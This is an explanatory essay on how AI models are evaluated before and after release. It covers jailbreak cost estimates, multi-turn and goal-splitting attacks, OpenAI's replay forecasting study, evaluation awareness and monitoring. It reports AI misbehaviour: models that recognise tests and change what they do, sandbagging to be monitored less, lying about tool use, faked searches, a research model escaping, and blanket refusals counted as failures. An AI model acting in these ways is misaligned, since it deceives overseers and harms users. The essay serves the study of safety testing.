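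The first row comes from UK AISI's trends report and the other two from Davies, who works there. In the first comparison, the testers broke the weaker system with a vulnerability that was already public, but had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the stronger one. The difference between topics helps to explain a common pattern that Davies describes, in which a model looks robust in its system card but people quickly post its toxic answers online. The card may be accurate about the requests that the company worked hardest to block, while it is much easier to get answers to others. Protection can also vary within a single category of misuse, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

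These times are small samples. If two systems were equally hard to break and the time to a jailbreak were purely random, one search on each would give at least a tenfold difference about 18% of the time and at least a 40-fold difference about 5% of the time. Expert searches aren't purely random, and the need for a new technique to break the stronger system is separate evidence that it really was stronger. But a difference between five hours and seven would be very weak evidence that one system was harder to break.

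Average success rates are a cruder measure. Raconteur, a business magazine, reports that 1.8 million attempts in AISI's tests of 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one success in 29 attempts. That average doesn't show which models would have withstood a day of attacks.

Hours of human work may also become a poor measure as attacks are automated, because an attacker with automated tools spends money on computing and needs less time. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI runs its own automated search for jailbreaks and planned to continue it after releasing GPT-5.6.

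FAR.AI, a research group, therefore measures the effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI's attacks found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but a better attack could cost less. AISI often needed only hours to find universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and a few hours of an expert's time usually cost much less than $14,000. However, AISI may have had better access than an ordinary attacker.

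AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. That delay protects the public from most individuals acting alone, unless they find an expert's jailbreak online and copy it.

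## Why behaviour in use differs from behaviour in tests

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in real use. More tests don't necessarily narrow it, because if the test questions are unlike what people ask, adding more of the same kind only makes the estimate of test performance more precise.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release. But a model that never noticed a test could still behave differently in use. The gap has four main causes:

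- Test prompts differ from the requests people actually send.
- Many tests ask a single question, while real use can be a long exchange.
- Models may recognise a test and change what they do.
- Developers and customers change the system after the test by adding tools, instructions or updates.

A remedy for one cause may do nothing for the others. For example, longer test conversations don't help much if the model can detect that it is being tested.

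### Test prompts unlike real requests

Developers often choose test prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for instance, are real messages that made an earlier model misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of this test with how often the same models misbehaved in ChatGPT.

Failures were far more common in the test, as one would expect. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 5.4% of the difficult prompts about sexual content, while about 0.07% of all its answers in ChatGPT contained forbidden sexual content. The test could still be useful if it showed which of two models would behave worse in use, but sometimes it didn't:

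| Harm and models compared | Unsafe answers to difficult prompts | Forbidden answers per 100,000 in use |
|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | rose from 1.8% to 4.1% | fell from 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Help with other crime, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | fell from 7.7% to 0.0% | fell from 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Support for extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | stayed at 0.0% | rose from 0.8 to 4.6 |

The test predicted a change in the wrong direction for violent crime, and for other crime it suggested that OpenAI had solved a problem that had barely changed. All four models scored 0.0% on the extremism prompts, although the rate in use rose and fell between releases (the rates for the earlier models are based on only a few cases each). This may be partly because prompts that made an older model fail are a poor guide to what will make a newer one fail.

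A test can also leave out whole groups of users. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) describes two ways a request can lead to harm. Someone may ask for something harmful, such as instructions for hurting themselves, or ask an innocent question that is dangerous to answer badly, such as what dose of a drug to take. A test made up only of harmful requests misses the person asking about the dose, much as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery of ordinary users.

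The scoring may be as unrealistic as the prompts. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in crisis needs a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the paper's statement that in such a case "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic recommends counting harmful answers and needless refusals separately, and having psychologists, biologists or other experts define a good answer.

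Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the answers, which adds another source of error. Business Standard gives the example of a grader that rates an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Scores can also change with the format of the questions, such as whether they are multiple-choice and how the options are ordered. Customers don't normally use models in that format, so a score that depends on it is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

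### Single questions and long exchanges

Anthropic's paper uses a romance scam to illustrate the problem with testing single questions. A user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner and asks for advice one step at a time. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation amounts to a plan for targeting vulnerable people. If a test included only one of those questions, evaluators would have no reason to fail the model for answering it.

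Anthropic therefore wants testers to grade whole conversations. One AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model writes, so the conversation can take a different course each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

This rule is sensible, but it means scores for conversations and single questions aren't directly comparable. If a model had a 2% chance of failing at each answer, independently of the others, it would fail about 18% of conversations with ten answers. Some of the difference in scores arises because a conversation gives a model more chances to fail.

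Testing models in longer conversations can reveal differences that single requests do not. When Anthropic tested how its models respond to users at risk, Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on single requests that clearly involved risk, answering 97.2% and 98.6% appropriately. In longer conversations, their scores were 56% and 86%.

Researchers have known for some time that defences can do well in automated tests and still fail against people. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people who attacked defended models over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had let through fewer than 10% of automated single-message attacks. The human attacks differed in both the type of attacker and the number of messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

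In a larger comparison from 2026, Cisco, which sells networking and security products, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several messages. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from a few percent with single prompts to nearly 25% with the longer attacks, and against Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%. The rate against Claude models also started at a few percent but rose only to between 11% and 16%. With single prompts alone, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models would have seemed about equally resistant.

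Cisco found failure rates from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations, with the models ranked in a different order. Amazon's three Nova models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate of any model in conversations, 7.89%. The extra chances to attack in a conversation can't explain a lower failure rate, so Cisco's two tests must have differed in more than length, perhaps in what the attackers asked for or how they asked. Single-prompt failure rates therefore can't be multiplied by a fixed factor to predict failure rates in conversations.

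Long exchanges matter more when the model can act. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL built a program that splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps and adapts them as it goes. They tested it on tool-using models in 176 scenarios. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that, for some models, it roughly doubled how often the agent completed the harmful task, compared with asking outright. Petersen also mentions a real attack, which Meta admitted in June. The attackers talked the company's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, without using any malicious code.

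### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure it, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 in a range of standard tests. They used three measures:

| Measure | In standard tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked whether the exchange is a test, answers yes | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
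| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

GPT-5.2 could almost always identify a test when asked. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the error was often understandable, because some of those users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

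The model could spot tests when asked, but it was much less likely to mention unprompted that it was being tested. In the alignment tests, however, where an accurate picture of the model's tendencies matters most, it reasoned about oversight in 62% to 76% of samples. AI monitors that read this reasoning judged that it influenced the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed ordinary conversations. Their judgements about causes are weaker evidence than an experiment that removed the model's awareness of being tested and measured what changed.

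In an extreme case, such awareness could badly distort a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a conversation as a test, and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. If it distinguished tests from real conversations as reliably as the copy of GPT-5.2 did, it would misbehave in about 0.95% of real conversations and in at most 0.011% of tests. The tests would underestimate the problem by a factor of at least 86, and adding more questions in the same style would not correct this. Nobody has shown that a released model behaves this way.

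Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen its models change their behaviour in some scenarios after recognising a test. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its safety argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also considers the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test of dangerous abilities. A misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or to be monitored less afterwards.

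Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model may act with less restraint when it judges a target to be fake, and AISI offered this as one explanation for GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. Testers who find signs of awareness therefore know that a result is less reliable, but not whether it overstates or understates the danger.

The available measurements are also limited because they mostly count what models write down. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, remarks about being tested fell from 10.3 to 2.2 per 100,000 answers in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 may suspect tests less often, or it may just mention its suspicions less. Anthropic accepts that its own measures are imperfect.

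### Systems that change after the test

Testers examine a model with particular instructions, tools and settings, and any of these can change after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a leading system's capabilities depend on its prompting, its tools and the other systems it works with. The paper considers methods for anticipating misuse of such systems immature. OpenAI acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, by asking a question as a user would. A test of that kind can't show what the same model does once a customer connects it to a company's email.

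Cisco's study shows how much one setting can matter. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest failure rate in conversations, 88%, with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on cut that rate by more than 40 points, or roughly half. Reasoning was off by default, and Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that mentioned the difference. A company could read an accurate report on the model with reasoning on, then unknowingly deploy the much weaker default.

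Behaviour also varies while a model is in use under the same name. Williams and colleagues tracked GPT-5-series models week by week and found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. For the categories that varied most, the difference between models was larger. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during those weeks, and users' requests may also have changed. The study can't separate these influences, but whatever the cause, a single figure measured at launch would have gone out of date.

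Giving a model new instructions can immediately make its test results out of date. New instructions were the reported cause of Grok's antisemitic posts. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to retest a system after it changes addresses this problem directly, but the advice is not binding, and only the customer knows about some changes.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to narrow the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. In their method, deployment simulation, they take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. AI graders check these answers for misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. After release, the same graders check the model's real conversations, and the researchers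 compare the two rates.

Suppose 50 of 100,000 replayed answers contain a made-up fact, so the forecast for real use is the same rate. If graders later find 100 per 100,000 in real use, the forecast was too low by a factor of two. Most traditional tests produce no prediction that can be checked this way.

The method deals with several causes of the gap at once. The prompts come from ordinary users, many come partway through a long exchange, and little about them suggests a test. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In early experiments, letting the replay run for several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

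The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally, and nine involved conduct such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made those for the earlier models in hindsight.

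A developer will first want to know whether a problem is likely to get better or worse. Among the kinds of harmful content that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those not tested with difficult prompts, replaying correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes of that size.

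Replaying did better than the difficult prompts in these data, but its lead is fragile. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were extremism scores that stayed at 0.0%, which the study counted as wrong because they predicted no change. Without extremism, replaying got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts got seven. The researchers could also identify the large changes only after the release. Over all 27 changes, large and small, replaying got 20 right and the difficult prompts got 16.

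Forecasts of the actual rates varied in quality. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
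| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best on lying about tools (first row), which became three times as common with GPT-5.4. A developer who had seen the forecast could have looked for the reason before release. For emotional dependence, the forecast was for a slight improvement, but the rate more than doubled. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it reassures the developer.

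### Where the forecasts failed

Replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than the simplest forecast, which is that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error, on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, was no lower. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that their method has a consistent bias, which reduces its accuracy most when there is little change to predict.

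Replaying did beat the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours replaying, because the behaviours were selected for having changed. But assuming no change can never warn of a new problem, however accurate it is on average, so a developer deciding what to investigate before a release may reasonably prefer a forecast that sometimes correctly warns of one.

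The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match) between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it supported extremism, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The 0.91 is therefore good evidence that the forecasts are roughly the right size, but not that replaying adds much to what OpenAI already knew.

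The worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method had predicted that the behaviour would fall to about a sixth of its previous rate, but it became three times as common.

Calculator hacking is also the study's best example of discovering a new kind of misalignment. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through replayed conversations would have revealed it before that release. It was the only significant new kind they knew of in that ChatGPT traffic, so the method's success rests on a single, fairly common behaviour. The method could detect a fault and still be badly wrong about how common it would be in a later model.

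To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own time in use. Because the conversations matched, any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself, which caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that their software for generating answers differed from the real product's, and they have since corrected it. The next release will test this correction better than any analysis of the last one can. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the product.

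The researchers publicly registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, but before looking at the results, they improved the method and registered a second set on April 20. The published forecasts come from this second set. On the original forecasts, chance could easily explain the lead over the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). In the final analysis, the lead was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but by then the researchers had seen the outcomes and corrected two mistakes in the data. Both corrections made their own method look worse, but they don't claim the result as confirmation.

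### Missing traffic, outside checks and agents

OpenAI used ordinary conversations but left out temporary chats, its own employees' use of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, everything sent through the API or Codex, and conversations with attached files. It also left out users who had not let it use their data to improve models. The forecasts are most reliable for the remaining traffic, and only for the "Thinking" versions of the models. A model could behave quite differently in another company's product, because that company writes the instructions.

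OpenAI also supplied the conversations, the models and the graders. Registering forecasts in advance limits how far researchers can adjust a result in their favour, but outsiders can't repeat the study without the private data. The graders may also be wrong, and they often rely on the model's written reasoning to catch deception. If future models reason less openly, the graders could miss the same misbehaviour before and after release, and the forecast would still look accurate.

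Williams and colleagues also tested an alternative that outsiders could use. For each new model, they replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were correct about which of two models would behave worse 63.9% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. An independent group could learn something from this method, though the conversations are two or three years old.

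Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on the state of the outside world. A model connected to live systems during a replay could also cause the damage the test was meant to predict, for example by deleting a file or sending a message. The researchers instead had another AI model make up plausible tool responses, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff.

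At first, when a GPT-5.4-based judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed, and the original session is much less useful to the simulator if the new model takes a very different path from the old one.

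### Attackers and rare catastrophes

Replaying ordinary traffic through a new model is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will have trouble, but it is a poor way to learn what a determined attacker could do. Few conversations in a random sample come from skilled attackers, and the messages in those few were written to exploit the old model. The new model may refuse them all and still have weaknesses of its own that nobody has looked for yet.

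The replay also stops after one answer, so the user in it can't react to a refusal as Cisco's attackers did. The study excluded the API, which attackers can use to automate their attempts.

Past conversations may also be a poor guide to how people will use a model's new abilities. If the old model was bad at breaking into networks, few people will have asked it for help with that, but more may ask once a better model is out. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

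The method misses rare catastrophes even without an attacker. In the study's example, a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. The researchers suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for that choice. This would make better use of a limited sample, but it can only work if some of the old conversations came close to causing the disaster. Williams and colleagues still want developers to use other tests designed for dangers that no past user has come near.

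## Testing before release and monitoring after it

If tests predict real use this imperfectly, developers could put less effort into testing models before release and more into monitoring them afterwards and correcting what goes wrong. The best argument for this is that harm often depends on facts a tester can't learn by examining a model.

### Harm that depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should open the attached form, as thousands of honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model, so the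 model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. Someone developing a pathogen would mostly ask about ordinary bioengineering, and a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context later. None of these people needs a jailbreak, so a model could pass every safeguard evaluation and still help all of them.

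Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build safety into the model, because an investigator reviewing an account has more evidence than a model answering one request. The account may contain hundreds of requests, and sometimes the attack has already happened and shows what they were for.

Their essay does not go as far as the proposal to replace testing with monitoring. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they still want red-teamers to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They also rely less on monitoring by developers than on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners. In 2024 they admitted that nobody had reliable evidence of how well developers' monitoring worked, because the companies disclosed so little.

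### Replies to the argument

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it doesn't help to rule out either kind in general. The phishing example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because an innocent email and a malicious one can be identical. A working exploit for an unpatched browser flaw has far fewer innocent uses. Defenders also write such exploits, but a developer can supply some of the missing context by checking who the customer is, as in the restricted releases of Mythos.

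Their biology example is less convincing now. They argued that the approach was hopeless because a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping bioterrorists. Two years later, Anthropic did something close to that when it redirected almost all biology questions away from Claude Fable 5, which it believed could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Whether it is reasonable to block a whole field depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

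The argument also counts more against testing a model alone than against testing in general. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, agree that safety is a property of the whole system in use, including its tools, its memory and the people who check its work, and conclude that developers should test systems over long interactions. Tests can also take the developer's monitoring into account. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, it considered how likely OpenAI was to ban an attacker before the attack succeeded. A capability evaluation doesn't need to establish anyone's purpose, because it measures the most that any user could get from the model.

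### What monitoring needs in order to replace a test

A developer can safely leave a fault for monitoring to find only if someone will notice the harm, the harm is reversible, and someone can stop it before it becomes serious. How far these conditions hold varies a great deal between cases:

| Case | Will someone notice? | Is the harm reversible? | Can someone stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
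| A hosted chatbot gives bad advice | Often, if many users get it | Usually | Usually, within days |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | The developer often won't | Often not, and neither is the release | Not by withdrawing the model |
| A model helps with a single catastrophic attack | Perhaps | No | Only if someone acts before the attack |

OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within three days and needed about two more to return everyone to the old version. That is close to the best case for monitoring, because the flattery was conspicuous. Bad advice is often harder to notice. Kasneci and Kasneci worry most about errors that look plausible. Someone who has had many good answers from a chatbot stops checking, and then a rare serious error gets through. A patient harmed by taking the wrong dose may never connect the harm to the chatbot's advice. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI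 in Health* (2026) suggests that monitoring should follow users' health as well as the model's answers, but warns that separate organisations hold the data. The developer has the conversation but not the outcome, which the hospital records. Monitoring could replace tests for faults of tone or trivial mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for testing medical advice.

When people run a published model on their own computers, the developer can't see their requests or withdraw their copies if it hears of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model for others, including an open one, to monitor and report misuse. This would help catch misuse by customers of hosting companies, but an attacker can avoid it by running a private copy. Ziosi and colleagues describe hidden marks in a model's output that could show which model produced it. These may help investigators afterwards,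 but they don't prevent the misuse. Email scanners and other defences outside the model still work, but the developer's own last chance to prevent harm is before publication.

When someone uses a model to help with a catastrophic attack, the time available to stop it depends on the type of attack. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials and grow the pathogen, so an alert about a suspicious request might give the police weeks to act. But an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack in minutes. The developer can't plan to learn from the first failure in either case.

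Relying on monitoring for rare catastrophes moves some of the testing from the model to the monitor. That testing still has to come before release, because the developer needs to know that the monitor works. OpenAI, for example, tested its monitor for GPT-5.6 and found that it caught 94.8% of a difficult set of biology cases. Monitoring customers also does nothing about harm that a model causes while it is still inside the company.

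### How medicines are tested and watched

Medicine regulators use both testing and monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires clinical trials before it approves a drug and keeps collecting safety information afterwards. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one later safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals from the market, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

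Few people conclude that drug trials are worthless, even though about a third of the 222 medicines that passed them turned out to have dangers the trials had missed. Only 1.4% of the medicines were withdrawn, and most of the other affected drugs stayed on sale with better information about their risks. The 222 also leave out every drug that failed in trials and never reached patients, much as the public record of AI failures leaves out the faults that testers caught.

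Drug trials are also too small and too short to find every side effect. MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common FDA approved drugs* reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 1,000 patients could still affect as many as one in about 330. One that affects one in 5,000 people has an 82% chance of not appearing in a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people, but it would affect about 200 people once a million had taken the drug.

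The FDA plans for drugs to be studied after approval as well as before. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of 110 new medicines approved from 2009 to 2012 (88%) came with at least one requirement for further study. Downing drew the same lesson from his own results and wanted everyone involved in drug development to produce useful evidence "both before and after regulatory approval", according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*.

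Some of the results suggest that weaker evidence before approval leads to more safety problems afterwards. Safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among medicines with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on preliminary evidence of benefit, and 1.9 times as frequent among those approved close to a regulatory deadline. But these medicines may differ from the others in many ways, such as the diseases they treat. Medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events, so a quick review is evidently not a problem in itself.

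The failure rate also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), more than twice the share that Downing and colleagues found. But that count includes new entries among the ordinary warnings on a drug's label, and only six drugs got a new boxed warning. Counting every jailbreak as a safety failure similarly raises the failure rate for AI models.

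### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Attackers deliberately look for weaknesses in an AI system that its testers missed, and may share what they find with thousands of others. Drug side effects can also appear in patients a trial left out, but not because anyone is searching for those patients. Antibiotics are a partial exception among medicines because bacteria evolve resistance to them, but bacteria do not use the trial's results to do so.

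A pill sold ten years after approval should contain the same drug as the pills in the trial, but an AI model changes far more often. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, which is about the Pentagon, argues that such changes make a policy of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. Frequent changes also make monitoring harder. The first safety event for a medicine typically came after four years, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. By the time enough reports of a rare fault have accumulated, most customers may be using a different model, and nobody will know whether it has the same fault.

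A medical trial gives people with a particular illness a set dose and measures an outcome chosen in advance, such as survival. There is no agreement on what counts as a dose of a chatbot, or on which outcome would show that it is safe. A result for one group of users may also be weak evidence about another group that uses the same model for something else. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) also rejects the wider comparison with product safety.

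These differences make a test of an AI model less informative than a good medical trial. But they are no reason to prefer monitoring alone, because attackers can hide from monitors too, and updates make old incident reports less useful.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. Microsoft's limited preview of the Bing chatbot quickly revealed that it behaved badly in long conversations, because users could see that something was wrong. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update didn't reveal that the model flattered users, because they enjoyed it. A trial group is therefore good at finding problems that people dislike, but to find other problems the developer has to know what to measure. A small group will also miss rare faults.

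A staged release has a different purpose when the danger is a skill such as hacking. The first users of Claude Mythos Preview got access so that they could repair software before attackers had an equally capable model. The benefit of such a release therefore depends on who gets access first and how quickly they work.

### Monitoring use and reporting incidents

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that detecting harmful behaviour helps only if the alert reaches a suitable reviewer, human or automated. When a research model escaped on September 20, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert quickly, but staff were slow to stop the run. In the July breach, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Neither case involved a released product, but they suggest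 that a developer may respond slowly to an alert, or may learn of its role in an incident only after the affected company has contained it.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measure whether a monitor raises an alert at the right moment. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, many of them simulated. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, and in others, hidden instructions hijack the agent. A monitor gets credit only if its first alert comes after the agent commits to something harmful and no later than the step that achieves the attacker's goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but none of the 17 monitor versions tested was good at timing its alert when the user had split up the goal.

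The researchers also let a monitor flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. At that rate, a service with 10 million harmless conversations could have up to a million false alarms, far more than people could review.

Outsiders have little information about how models behave in use. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics, but that disclosure is limited overall. Public collections of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, depend on voluntary reports and are hard to combine. They can alert people to a new kind of harm, but they can't show how common it is without data on how many people use each model. Fifty reports would suggest a much lower rate of harm for a model with a million users than for one with a thousand.

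*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should take the lead in collecting this information and linking it to decisions about safeguards, because companies have little incentive to share it. Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control* reports that Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants much faster incident reports, with data available to governments and developers in real time. Reports that reach a regulator months after an incident can still improve the next round of tests, but they come too late to help stop an attack.

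### How developers handle reported jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks come to light because outsiders find them and want to tell the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that reporting them is needlessly difficult. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks.

They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's rules prohibit participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security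 flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which don't let users describe the jailbreak method. xAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

xAI may have fixed the fault without replying, so one unanswered email doesn't prove that it ignored the problem. But a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether to keep waiting or warn someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral, because they would benefit from better terms for people who find jailbreaks. Their complaint about secrecy, though, is based on the companies' own rules, which anyone can check.

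Secrecy is clearly justified until the developer has fixed the fault. The case for it is weaker afterwards but doesn't disappear, because repairing a classifier is often less final than repairing ordinary software, and someone who sees exactly how an old jailbreak worked may find a variation that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the fault or a deadline has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments, and other developers whose models have the same weakness. The current agreements don't clearly permit warning a second company, which is hard to defend when a universal jailbreak works on both companies' models.

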